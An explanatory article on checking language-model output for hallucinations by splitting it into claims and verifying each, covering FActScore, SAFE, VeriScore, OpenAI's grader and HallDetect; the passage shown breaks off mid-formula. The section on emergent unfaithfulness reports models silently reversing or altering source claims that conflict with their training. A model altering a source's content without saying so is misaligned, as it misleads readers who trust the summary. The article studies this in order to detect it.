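# Verifying claims extracted from documents with automated fact-checking tools to catch hallucinations

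## What is checked: claims, references and kinds of hallucination

A hallucination is a statement that a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, presents as fact although it is false or has no basis in the model's source material. People use language models to summarise reports, pull figures out of medical records and answer questions about long documents, and wrong answers read as smoothly as correct ones. One remedy is automated claim checking, in which a program breaks the model's output into single factual claims and compares each one with evidence before anyone relies on it.

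The number of errors to catch depends heavily on the model. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* tested how accurately models extracted data from 80 pivotal cancer studies. Two small open models, Gemma 3 27B and GPT OSS 20B, were right less than 20% of the time. DeepSeek 3.1, which is far larger, reached 77.6%, and a GPT model from OpenAI reached 99.2%.

### The four steps

A check begins with claim extraction, which turns a text into a list of claims that a program can check one by one. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, and an atomic claim makes only one assertion, so it cannot be partly true. Many claims need rewriting before they make sense alone, a step researchers call decontextualisation. For example, "It enrolled 240 of them" becomes "The Sydney migraine trial enrolled 240 adults".

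The program then looks for evidence in a reference, which is the text or collection it checks the claim against, such as a source document, a patient record, Wikipedia or the web. A verifier compares the claim with the evidence and gives a verdict. The verifier may be a general language model or an entailment model, which is trained to judge whether one text follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the last step, called routing, someone or a preset rule acts on the verdict by releasing the claim, correcting it, dropping it or sending it to a person.

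Everything here except the routing comes from research on human misinformation. Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021), in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, credit Vlachos and Riedel with proposing in 2014 that programmers treat journalistic fact-checking as a sequence of language-processing tasks: identifying claims, finding evidence and producing a verdict. The field lacked data, since the 2014 collection held only 106 claims. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) supplied 185,445. Annotators wrote short claims from Wikipedia sentences and altered many of them, for instance by negating them or swapping one name for another. In a separate round, annotators who did not know a claim's source sentence looked for evidence in Wikipedia and labelled the claim.

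The FEVER team also built a baseline program, which retrieved likely pages, selected sentences from them and passed those to an entailment model. It labelled 50.91% of claims correctly, compared with about 33% for guessing, but only 31.87% when it also had to produce the right evidence. Those scores are old, but the design is still in use. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes extracting claims, retrieving evidence and classifying each claim as a common way to check model output, and likens it to traditional fact-checking.

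Journalists check claims whose truth the public would want to know and skip obvious ones such as "water is wet", while a checker of model output usually checks every claim in the text, because nobody knows beforehand which one a reader will act on.

### One passage, five claims

Suppose a language model has to summarise this invented passage from a trial report:

> The trial enrolled 240 adults with migraine at a hospital in Sydney, the capital of Australia. Patients who took the drug had two fewer migraine days a month than patients who took a placebo. The hospital's researchers called the effect modest, while the manufacturer called it a breakthrough.

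The capital of Australia is Canberra, so the passage contains a mistake. We assume that the rest is accurate and that the summary yields five claims.

| Claim | Against the passage | Against the world |
|---|---|---|
| Patients on the drug had two fewer migraine days a month than patients on placebo. | supported | true |
| The trial enrolled 420 adults. | contradicted | false |
| The hospital's researchers called the effect a breakthrough. | contradicted | false |
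| Patients took the drug twice a day. | not enough information | unknown |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia. | supported | false |

A faithfulness error is a claim that the source document does not support, whether or not it is true. The summary's three faithfulness errors are the changed number, the misattributed opinion and the invented dose. A factual error is a false claim, whether or not a document contains it. The changed number and the misattributed opinion are also factual errors, as is the claim about Sydney. The invented dose is not a factual error if patients did take the drug twice a day, even though the model could not have got that from the passage.

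A verifier that compares the claim about Sydney with the passage correctly returns "supported", because the passage does support it, and a better verifier would return the same verdict. Only a different reference, such as an encyclopedia, can expose the error, and then somebody has to decide which of the two references takes precedence.

Researchers who label real summaries use finer categories. The list in *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries* (2025) includes entity errors (the wrong person or thing, or a wrong attribute of it), circumstance errors (a wrong place or time) and out-of-article errors, which would cover the invented dose. It also includes wrongly linked statements, as when a summary turns a sequence of events into cause and effect. Omissions are another kind of error. Clinicians reviewed 171 cases by hand for *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), a dataset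 of information that a program extracted from hospital discharge summaries, and the most common errors were omissions (231) and incorrect attributes (157). A claim checker can't detect omissions because it checks only the claims that are present. For example, the migraine summary never mentions the manufacturer, and none of the five verdicts in the table shows that anything is missing.

### What counts as a hallucination

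"Hallucination" covers both kinds of error, and researchers have defined it differently. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) counted anything in a summary that the document does not support as a hallucination. They called it intrinsic if it misrepresents material in the document and extrinsic if it adds material from outside. By their definition, the misattributed opinion is intrinsic and the dose is extrinsic.

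Maynez and colleagues also checked how often the additions were true. Three annotators judged each summary of 500 BBC articles. More than 70% of the one-sentence summaries contained hallucinations, most of them extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were wrong. The systems date from 2020, so these rates are not a guide to current models. Some additions were correct. For example, one model added the year 2016 to a summary about the London mayoral election, although the article did not mention the year. The researchers considered such additions acceptable when they are factual and improve the summary. That seems too lenient for extraction, because a reader who sees a figure in a list of extracted data will assume that it came from the document.

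*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) redefines hallucination as inconsistency with what the model had access to, either in its input or in its training data. It treats factuality as a separate matter that requires an outside authority. In one of its examples, a model whose training data end in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. After Paris 2024 that answer is a factual error but not a hallucination, because it agrees with the training data. In another, a model is given a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and is asked where, according to the document, they took place. The answer "Paris" is true but counts as a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

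Models sometimes correct their sources without being asked, though how often is disputed. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, gave nine models sets of facts to turn into sentences, some with names or dates swapped. Although told to preserve every value, Llama 4 Scout changed the false date it was given for the Battle of White Mountain, 2013, to the true one, 1620. Such cases were rare. The large models averaged 4.92 out of 5 for faithfulness on false input and 4.94 on true input.

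Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, found a much bigger effect. They wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for a central claim, which agreed with what models had learned in one version and conflicted with it in the other. When asked to summarise the documents, every model was less faithful to the conflicting version, by between 3.8 and 32.3 percentage points. Some failures, such as refusing to summarise, were easy to see, but on safety-related documents, one version of the model Tulu 3 70B reversed the source's claim without indicating the change 46.9% of the time.

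The choice of material probably explains much of the disagreement. Zahraei and colleagues included health misinformation and social prejudice, subjects on which developers train models to intervene, and found almost no effect where a model had no firm prior knowledge. Kochelka and colleagues used local Czech and Slovak facts, and even their large models sorted true, false and fictional sets correctly only a little over half the time. Either way, a silent correction is the reverse of the claim about Sydney, because a check against the source will flag it and a check against an encyclopedia will let it through.

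Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, argue that all these definitions share three components: a reference that settles what is true, a view of how much of it is available to the model, and a policy for conflicts between sources. The definitions differ in how they specify each component. Given an input *x*, a reference *W* and a policy *P*, every atomic claim *c* in the output receives a value *T*(*x*, *c*) of true, false or unknown, and the output hallucinates if at least one claim is false. In one of their examples, a model reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street but, when asked for his address, replies that he is fictional and has none. This reply is a hallucination if the reference is the passage, but correct if the reference is the real world. Under this definition the invented dose is unknown and therefore not a hallucination, whereas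 Maynez and colleagues would count it as one. A claim that a technique "reduces hallucinations" by a given percentage therefore means little unless the reader knows which reference was used.

### The three verdicts

A verifier with the full set of labels can return "supported", "contradicted" (many papers use "refuted") or "not enough information". Guo and colleagues prefer "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" because most systems never assess the evidence itself.

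Claims that the source contradicts need a different response from claims it does not address. The passage that contradicts the figure of 420 gives the correct figure, 240, so a program or an editor can substitute it. The passage does not address the dose, so it offers no replacement. The claim about the dose may still be true, and another document might settle it. Some checkers use only two labels, as Yang and colleagues note, so they cannot distinguish claims that the evidence refutes from claims it does not address.

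The border between "refuted" and "not enough information" is not always sharp. Thorne and colleagues discuss the claim "Shakira is Canadian" and a sentence describing her as a Colombian singer. The FEVER guidelines called for "not enough information" where most readers would say "refuted", because a person can hold two citizenships and annotators were not to use their own knowledge. A strict annotator might treat the misattributed opinion the same way, since researchers could in principle call one effect both modest and a breakthrough. When five people labelled the same FEVER claims, their agreement was 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Some apparent verifier errors are disagreements of this sort.

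### Where the reference comes from

Checking is easiest when the reference comes with the task, as when a model summarises a report or extracts data from it. A checker can search the whole report, so if a careful search finds no mention of a dose given in the model's output, the dose did not come from the report.

Often, though, the program has to search for its evidence in Wikipedia, a large archive or the open web. "Not enough information" then means only that the search found nothing. People miss evidence too. The FEVER annotators found 72.36% of the sentences found by experts who had no time limit, although many of the missing ones were redundant. The verdict also depends on the quality of the collection searched. Yang and colleagues point out that nobody can guarantee that large knowledge bases are trustworthy or inspect them by hand, and that a language model acting as verifier may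 itself hallucinate.

When nobody has written the answer down or the program can't access it, the program has to use a reference-free check. This relies on a model's own knowledge or on its consistency, which can be tested by asking the same question several times and comparing the answers. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) point out in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* that consistency checks detect inconsistency, which is only a proxy for error. A model that had learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia would pass because it would give the same answer every time.

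### Measuring a verifier

Recall is the share of erroneous claims that a verifier flags. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are erroneous. The false alarm rate is the share of correct claims that the verifier flags. All three depend on what counts as an error. A perfect check against the migraine passage has 100% recall for faithfulness errors, but it finds only two of the three known factual errors.

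They also depend on how common errors are. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination to Truth*, warn that the standard measures can mislead when one label far outnumbers the others. If *e* is the share of claims that are wrong, *r* the recall and *f* the false alarm rate, then

precision = *re* / (*re* + *f*(1 − *e*)).

A verifier's precision depends on how many errors there are to find. At DeepSeek 3.1's error rate in the oncology test, 1,000 claims would contain 224 errors. A hypothetical verifier with a recall of 75% and a false alarm rate of 5% would flag 168 of them along with 39 correct claims, a precision of 81%. At the GPT model's error rate there would be 8 errors, and the same verifier would flag 6 of them along with about 50 correct claims, a precision of 11%. Accuracy is an even worse guide, because a program that flagged nothing would classify 99.2% of the GPT model's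 claims correctly with a recall of zero.

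## FActScore and SAFE: splitting a text into claims and checking each one

A sentence written by a language model usually contains several claims. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) counted 4.4 facts per sentence in biographies by ChatGPT, and 40% of the sentences mixed facts that Wikipedia supported with facts that it did not. A single verdict works poorly for these mixed sentences. Annotators disagree about when to use a label for partial support, and if any error fails the whole sentence, a biography with a wrong date in every sentence scores no better than an invented one.

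Min and colleagues split each biography into atomic claims and reported the share that Wikipedia supports. Many later tools for checking long answers work the same way. Hu, Long and Wang (2024) call this pattern "decompose-then-verify" in *Decomposition Dilemmas*.

### Scoring a biography

If a response contains *n* claims and the reference supports *s* of them, its score is *s*/*n*. A model's FActScore is the average of these scores over the prompts it answers, so refusals do not count. The score is a kind of precision, but of the text rather than the verifier.

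The calculation rests on three assumptions: that nobody can dispute whether the reference supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the reference does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come fairly close to meeting them. The migraine report does not, because its hospital and its manufacturer disagree about the effect. For data extraction, the assumption of equal importance causes the most trouble, because a wrong dose lowers the score only as much as a wrong city.

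To obtain human scores, Min and colleagues sampled 183 people with Wikipedia pages, from famous to obscure, and asked three systems for a biography of each. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, split the biographies into claims, and annotators corrected the splits. Other annotators then used English Wikipedia to label each claim as supported, not supported or irrelevant. The work cost about $4 per biography. Two people labelled a tenth of the data and agreed on 88% to 96% of the claims, depending on the system.

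InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity, which could search the web, 71.5%. All three systems are long out of date. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure, and all three systems were less accurate near the end of a biography than near the beginning. Perplexity's citations did not help identify unsupported sentences, because it cited a source for 36.0% of the supported sentences and 37.6% of the unsupported ones.

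Min and colleagues also examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported claims. For each of 13, a single Wikipedia sentence contradicted the claim. Another seven would probably appear in Wikipedia if they were true, such as a role in the film *Cleopatra* that is on neither the actress's page nor the film's. The annotators treated such absences as evidence against the claim, which is reasonable for a film star's best-known roles but much less so for a minor detail. Five more were opinions, including a journalist's tribute to an actor that Perplexity had copied from Wikipedia as if it were fact. Three were annotation errors, typically because the information was missing from the person's own page, though in one case it was on the page of a publication he had worked for.

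### Replacing the annotators with a program

The automatic version of FActScore uses InstructGPT to split the text into claims, without human corrections. For each claim, a search program retrieves passages from Wikipedia, and a language model receives the passages, the claim and the question "True or False?". The verdict is the word to which the model assigns the higher probability. An optional second test hides the words of the claim one at a time and uses a model that draws on a text collection to calculate the probability of each hidden word. When both tests run, a claim counts as supported only if it passes both.

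The passages make a large difference. When ChatGPT judged InstructGPT's biographies from memory alone, it estimated their score at 82.1%, almost twice the human figure of 42.5%. With retrieved passages, its estimate was 47.6%. A small LLaMA model combined with the word-hiding test came closer, at 41.1%, and was nearly exact for ChatGPT's biographies. For Perplexity's, however, the same combination was about ten points too low, while ChatGPT with passages was less than one point off. Min and colleagues report an error rate below 2%, but reaching it for all three systems required a different verifier for Perplexity than for the other two, and choosing the right one required the human labels.

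The error rate is also easy to misread because it is the difference between two averages, so opposite mistakes cancel out. Suppose a text has 100 claims, of which 58 are supported, and a verifier wrongly passes 10 unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10 supported ones. It estimates that 58% of the claims are supported, so its error rate is zero, although 20 of its verdicts are wrong. Its recall is 76% (32 of the 42 unsupported claims) and its false alarm rate is 17% (10 of the 58 supported claims).

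In the tests, ChatGPT judged individual claims better than the LLaMA combination did, but most of its mistakes were unsupported claims that it passed, so the errors added up instead of cancelling out. Someone ranking models could reasonably prefer the LLaMA combination, but deciding which extracted figures to trust requires correct verdicts on individual claims, which FActScore's headline accuracy does not measure.

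Automation made large comparisons affordable. Min and colleagues scored 6,500 biographies by 12 models and by human writers. Scoring them by hand would have cost $26,000. GPT-4 and ChatGPT were about equally precise, but GPT-4 produced 61 claims per biography and ChatGPT 37. FActScore gave GPT-4 no credit for the additional information, and it does not penalise omissions. In one of their examples, every statement about Mary I of England may be correct, but the text never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

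### SAFE and F1@K

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), published by Wei and colleagues in 2024, applies the method to subjects other than biography. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), a language model extracts the claims, resolves vague references in each one, and removes those irrelevant to the user's question. SAFE then runs several web searches for each claim and judges it by the results.

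Searching for each claim separately removes the dependence on Wikipedia's coverage, but each claim is then checked against a different set of pages, which nobody has vetted in advance.

The same work introduced F1@K, a measure that rewards a response for the amount of correct information in it as well as for precision. A response has *S* supported claims out of *T* in total, and *K* is the number of supported claims that a reader would ideally like to have. Then

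precision *P* = *S*/*T*

recall *R* = min(1, *S*/*K*)

F1@K = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

Recall here is the number of supported claims divided by *K*, capped at 1. It does not measure how many errors a verifier catches. All the responses in the table below are hypothetical. The first row shows a response with 40 supported and 10 unsupported claims when *K* is 64.

| Supported | Unsupported | Precision | Recall | F1@64 |
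|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.625 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 64 | 64 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The measure is designed to give a very low score to a short answer, even one with no errors. Amatya and colleagues saw a real example when they trained a model with a method called FAITH, which taught it to give extremely short answers. Its biographies averaged 0.6 claims. It had the highest precision of the six models compared, at 0.374, but its recall was 0.019.

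As the last row of the table shows, a response with 64 unsupported claims scores nearly as well as one with 10, because its additional correct claims offset the unsupported ones. That may be acceptable when comparing chatbots, but nobody would accept more errors in a table of trial results in exchange for more entries.

The score also depends on *K*. The response in the first row would score 0.89 with *K* = 32 and 0.53 with *K* = 100. Researchers often set *K* to the median number of claims among the models they are comparing. Amatya and colleagues found that changing which models are compared could therefore change the score of an identical response by more than 0.1.

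F1@K also doesn't account for which facts a response contains. Amatya and colleagues found that supported claims earned credit even when they were repetitive or irrelevant to the question. One of the training methods they tested rewarded a model for supported claims, and 36% of that model's biographies contained true but irrelevant claims. For all the models that wrote long answers, removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general questions.

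### How extraction goes wrong

A verifier checks only the claims that the extraction step produces. Suppose a summary contains this sentence: "The manufacturer called the drug a breakthrough, and adults who took it had two fewer migraine days a month than adults on placebo." Here are four bad ways to extract claims from it.

| Extracted claim | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| The drug was a breakthrough. | The words that made this somebody's opinion are gone, and no evidence can settle what remains. |
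| Adults had two fewer migraine days a month. | The comparison with placebo is gone. |
| Adults who took it had two fewer migraine days a month than adults on placebo. | A search program cannot know what "it" refers to. |
| Some of the adults were on placebo. | The claim is correct but trivial. |

Trivial claims inflate the score. If a text makes two claims and one is false, it scores 50%. Adding three trivial true claims raises the score to 80% without correcting the error.

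Hu and colleagues collected texts that a verifier had judged correctly as a whole but incorrectly after splitting. The splitting errors they found were lost context (including lost causal links and contrasts), ambiguous wording, excessive splitting and changes of meaning. In one example, a chatbot discusses the delays, budget and prospects of the Sukhoi Su-57, a Russian fighter jet. FActScore's extraction method produced eight claims, including "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which leaves out the aircraft's name and what the factor is supposed to affect.

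Song and colleagues released VeriScore in 2024 to fix these problems. Its extraction model reads each sentence along with its neighbours, so it can fill in names during extraction and needs no separate rewriting step. It extracts only claims that evidence could verify, which should exclude opinions. Song and colleagues also argued that SAFE's relevance filter discards many claims that a program could have checked.

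From the passage about the Su-57, VeriScore's method extracted five clear claims and left out the last sentence, which says what the aircraft's success will depend on. Hu and colleagues consider this an omission, although a forecast of that kind probably could not have been verified. The pattern held more widely when they had GPT-4o label the extraction errors. FActScore's method split the text too finely far more often than VeriScore's, which tended to leave out context.

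Extracting a redundant claim wastes a search and distorts the score. If the extraction step drops a claim, that claim goes unchecked, and the sentence it came from looks the same to the reader as the sentences that passed.

Extraction can also correct an error before the verifier checks it. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) gives the example of a response with a false statement about the actor Lanny Flaherty. If the extraction model rewrites this as the true claim "Lanny Flaherty was born on December 18, 1949", the claim passes and the false statement stays in the text. This can happen because a language model does the extraction, and Zahraei and colleagues showed that models sometimes change content that conflicts with what they have learned.

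One defence is to check the extraction too. Huang proposes three tests, each using an entailment model. Completeness is the probability that the original text and the combined list of claims match in content, so it falls when something is missing. Correctness is the share of claims that follow from the original, so the altered birth date would lower it. The third test measures redundancy by grouping claims that entail one another and computing the entropy of the groups, −Σ *P*(*C*) log *P*(*C*), where *P*(*C*) is the share of claims in group *C*. The entropy is zero if all the claims are equivalent and rises with the number of distinct claims. A program that returned the original text unsplit would do well on completeness and correctness but score zero on entropy.

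Huang trained an entailment model for these tests on claims from 180 Wikipedia summaries, and it was right 99.1% of the time on test data built the same way. On MultiNLI, a standard set of entailment problems, its accuracy was 72.0%, while three of the four general-purpose models in the comparison exceeded 92%. The tests seem sensible, but running them on documents unlike Wikipedia summaries probably requires a different model.

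### When splitting helps

Splitting has drawbacks, and researchers have disagreed about whether it makes verdicts more accurate. Hu and colleagues tested this with a program that either passed a text to the verifier whole or split it with one of three methods, searched for evidence on each claim, and combined the scores into a verdict on the entire text. The third method, Wice, comes from a dataset of the same name.

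The figures below are balanced accuracy, which is the average of the program's accuracy on supported texts and its accuracy on unsupported texts. Guessing scores 50%. AlignScore and MiniCheck are entailment models. The Wikipedia claims average 34 tokens (words or parts of words), and the ChatGPT answers average 67.

| Verifier and texts | Unsplit | VeriScore | Wice | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
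| AlignScore, Wikipedia claims | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| MiniCheck, Wikipedia claims | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| MiniCheck, ChatGPT answers | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, ChatGPT answers | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting generally helps weak verifiers and harms strong ones. A weak verifier is more accurate on simple claims than on a complicated text. A strong one can handle the text as it is, so it gains little from splitting, and extraction mistakes and irrelevant search results still make it less accurate. The effect also depends on length. MiniCheck lost accuracy on the short Wikipedia claims with all three methods and gained slightly on the longer answers with two of them.

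The results don't fit that summary exactly. GPT-4o-mini was the strongest verifier on the ChatGPT answers, and it still gained two points from VeriScore's method. The more striking result is that FActScore's method hurt the better verifiers badly. It split the ChatGPT answers into 8.7 claims on average, compared with 5.1 for VeriScore, and lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by more than seven points.

Combining the verdicts causes part of the damage. Hu and colleagues took the harmonic mean of the claims' scores and called the text supported if the result exceeded 0.5. With eight claims at 0.95 and one at 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.49, so one mistaken verdict can fail a correct text. Longer lists of claims give more chances for such a mistake. If a verifier is 95% accurate per claim and its mistakes are independent, it gets all the verdicts right 77% of the time for five claims and 63% for nine.

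This part of the finding does not apply to a checker that reports on each claim separately, because a wrong verdict on one claim does not affect the others. Finding the wrong figure in a paragraph is useful even if the verdict on the whole paragraph gets no more accurate. Mistakes in extracting the claims still affect this kind of checker.

Some extraction errors can be fixed. Hu and colleagues asked a model to look for errors in the list of claims and then revise it. With FActScore's method on the ChatGPT answers, this raised balanced accuracy from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above the result for unsplit text. VeriScore's method gained only one point on the same answers, and neither method gained more than 0.6 points on a set of political claims. Revising the list therefore seems worthwhile mainly where the first pass split the text too much.

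### An audit of VeriScore's labels

All the verifiers in those experiments are from 2024 or earlier. Amatya and colleagues tested individual verdicts more recently, in an October 2026 audit of VeriScore. Two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims from model responses without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. VeriScore had accepted half of these claims and rejected the other half. Both researchers judged that 24 of the 300, or 8%, were not claims at all, although VeriScore's extraction step is supposed to pick out only verifiable claims.

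The two researchers agreed on 78% of the claims, and VeriScore's verdict matched theirs on 84% of those. This doesn't mean VeriScore is better than a person, because the 84% leaves out the claims the researchers disagreed on, which are presumably the hardest.

Where the researchers agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If the overall 84% refers to the same claims, these figures imply that it caught roughly 94% of the unsupported claims and wrongly rejected roughly 20% of the supported ones. That makes it a good first filter if someone has time to review the rejected claims, but a poor choice for deleting claims automatically. The sample had equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, so these rates may not hold for a text with few errors.

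The relevance filter's accuracy was even more uneven. It was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. Song and colleagues had criticized SAFE's filter for the same problem, which seems to persist with a newer model. A tool that checks extracted data would do better without such a filter, because each claim it wrongly removes goes unchecked.

When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. One run may check a claim that the next run misses, so a single run that finds no false claims is weaker evidence than it appears.

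The choice of reference source mattered even more. VeriScore checks each claim against ten web search results. When Amatya and colleagues instead checked the biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article, precision fell by about 20 points and the models' ranking changed. The Wikipedia passages supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web results had supported. Many of the others were presumably true but missing from the article, and VeriScore, like FActScore, gives such claims the same label as false ones.

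### OpenAI's grader

OpenAI uses the same approach to measure errors in ChatGPT's answers. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report released with the model, OpenAI gave its models web browsing and had them answer prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A grading model, also with web access, extracted the factual claims from each answer and looked for minor and major errors.

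In the chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* from OpenAI's report, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect, compared with 12.7% for its predecessor, o3. The rate was 9.6% for the faster gpt-5-main and 12.9% for its predecessor, GPT-4o. At least one major error appeared in 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's answers and 22.0% of o3's. gpt-5-thinking averaged 7.2 correct claims per answer and o3 averaged 7.7, so the improvement did not come from saying much less.

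The reliability of these figures depends on the grader. OpenAI had people independently judge the claims the grader had extracted, and their judgments matched the grader's 75% of the time. Staff then inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did. This is somewhat reassuring, but inspecting disagreements cannot reveal errors that both the grader and the people missed.

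The 75% agreement rate is also hard to reconcile with the error rates. The grader flagged at most 12.9% of any model's claims, so on a typical sample, people who accepted every flagged claim would have produced at most 12.9% disagreement. To reach 25%, they would also have had to reject about 12% of claims that the grader accepted, and then the people would have been the ones finding more errors. Most likely the sample contained an unusual number of difficult claims, but OpenAI's one-sentence account of the validation does not settle the matter.

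The error rate that the grader reports is the denominator of the earlier precision formula, *re* + *f*(1 − *e*). That total is 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking, so the grader's false alarm rate on that model's answers cannot be much higher than 4.5%, far below the roughly 20% that VeriScore's audit implies. Even a small false alarm rate would still matter. With a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 3%, the true error rates would be about 1.7% for gpt-5-thinking and 11.1% for o3, a ratio of more than six to one instead of the reported ratio of just under three to one. The ranking of the two models is fairly safe, but the more accurate a model is, the larger the share of its measured error rate that comes from the grader's mistakes.

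OpenAI's second test used public prompts from FActScore and from LongFact, a set of questions that ask for detailed answers about objects and concepts. The o3 model first listed every factual claim relevant to the prompt. It then received the claims in batches of ten, along with the original prompt and the full response, and used a browser to mark each one true, false or unsure. Supplying the full response lets the model look up what an unclear pronoun such as "it" refers to.

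OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* gives gpt-5-thinking an error rate of 1.0% on the FActScore biographies, and its *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* gives 3.7%. OpenAI reports that o3 made more than five times as many errors in both settings. In 2023, annotators found no support in Wikipedia for about 42% of ChatGPT's claims on the same kind of task. Models have plainly improved a great deal, but the 2023 figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's. The annotators counted a claim as unsupported if Wikipedia did not mention it, while o3, which checked the claims in OpenAI's tests, could search the whole web and answer "unsure".

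OpenAI's 2026 reports concentrate on difficult cases. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI used conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. It measured how often the new model made any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged ones significantly less often. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) covers a newer version of Sol and adds two sets of prompts, one typical of fact-heavy conversations and one made up of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. On all three sets, a grader with web access found that the newer Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than those of GPT-5.5 Instant, the model Sol was replacing in ChatGPT.

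OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports the same test on flagged conversations. Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones, with the largest gains at the settings where the model reasons least. OpenAI warns that error rates on such conversations are much higher than in ordinary use, so none of the 2026 results can be used to update the 4.5% figure.

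The choice of conversations may also make new models look better than they are. Each conversation was chosen because an earlier model got something wrong, and some of those errors were bad luck that would not recur if the same model answered again. A new model of equal quality would therefore repeat few of them. The comparison is fairer if neither model being compared produced the original errors. Counting repeats of a flagged error is easier than the rest of the grading, though, because a user has already pointed to the claim and the grader does not have to find it.

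Outsiders would struggle to repeat any of these tests, which draw on users' conversations. Results published by organisations other than OpenAI can also be hard to repeat. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which tracks how organisations report AI test results, lists 213 published results for GPT-5, 87% of them from third parties. For 202 of the 213, the publisher left out how much randomness the model was allowed, how long its answers could be, or both. Anyone repeating the test would need both settings.

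## HallDetect: checking claims against the text they came from

HallDetect checks a response against the document it was based on, while FActScore, SAFE and OpenAI's grader have to look for evidence in Wikipedia or on the web. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar presented it in August 2026 in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*. A small language model lists the claims and an entailment model judges them. The system runs on a single consumer graphics card.

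### Entailment models, AlignScore and MiniCheck

An entailment model assigns probabilities that add up to 1 to three answers: entailment, contradiction and neutral, which means neither. For the claim that the migraine trial enrolled 420 adults, a good model puts most of the probability on contradiction. For the invented dose, it puts most on neutral.

Models trained only on standard entailment data, which is mostly short texts, did poorly on real documents. AlignScore (Zha et al., 2023) did better after training on 4.7 million examples from many tasks. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) did better still with 35,000 examples, 14,000 of them made for the purpose.

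To make them, the researchers had GPT-4 write two sentences for each fact in a claim that supported the fact only when combined. GPT-4 then wrote one document containing all the sentences and other documents that each left one out. The claim was the same each time, but only the complete document supported it, so a model could not learn to judge the claim by the words it shared with the document. A second method started from real documents and removed their sentences one at a time.

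Tang and colleagues tested the MiniCheck models on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten datasets in which people labelled statements as supported or unsupported by a document. The best MiniCheck model had a balanced accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 70.4% for AlignScore and 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking the 13,000 test items cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. MiniCheck has only two verdicts, supported and unsupported.

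Trained verifiers work best on material like their training data. *FISCAL* (2025) tested a larger MiniCheck model on synthetic financial claims and measured 71.7% accuracy. Further training on *FISCAL*'s own financial data raised this to 86.7%, but accuracy on two outside sets of financial claims rose by only about 4 and 6 points.

### How HallDetect works

HallDetect first gives the response, without the source, to a language model of 7 to 9 billion parameters. It prompts the model to copy each claim exactly as written, even if the claim looks implausible or wrong. This is meant to keep the model from correcting errors during extraction, as in the example of Lanny Flaherty's birth date.

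Such changes seem to be rare. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two researchers checked 410 extracted claims by hand and found one that misstated the response and three that were missing. Oukelmoun and colleagues did not compare copying with paraphrasing, so it is unknown how many errors the instruction prevents. A claim copied word for word also keeps its pronouns, and the entailment model may not be able to tell who "she" is. Oukelmoun and colleagues name the resulting false contradictions as the main weakness of the pipeline.

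The program extracts at most ten claims, or four per sentence if that is fewer. Any claims beyond the limit go unchecked.

Next, HallDetect divides the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, which gives up to 31 overlapping passages. Long passages help when support for a claim is spread over several sentences, and short ones help when a single sentence contradicts the claim, since the entailment model may miss that sentence in a long text. If a passage exceeds the model's input limit, the program cuts off the end, so very long sources need a different approach.

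The entailment model, DeBERTa-v3-large, then compares every claim with every passage. For a claim *c* and passages *k*, the score is

*s*(*c*) = max over *k* of *P*(entailment | *k*, *c*) − max over *k* of *P*(contradiction | *k*, *c*).

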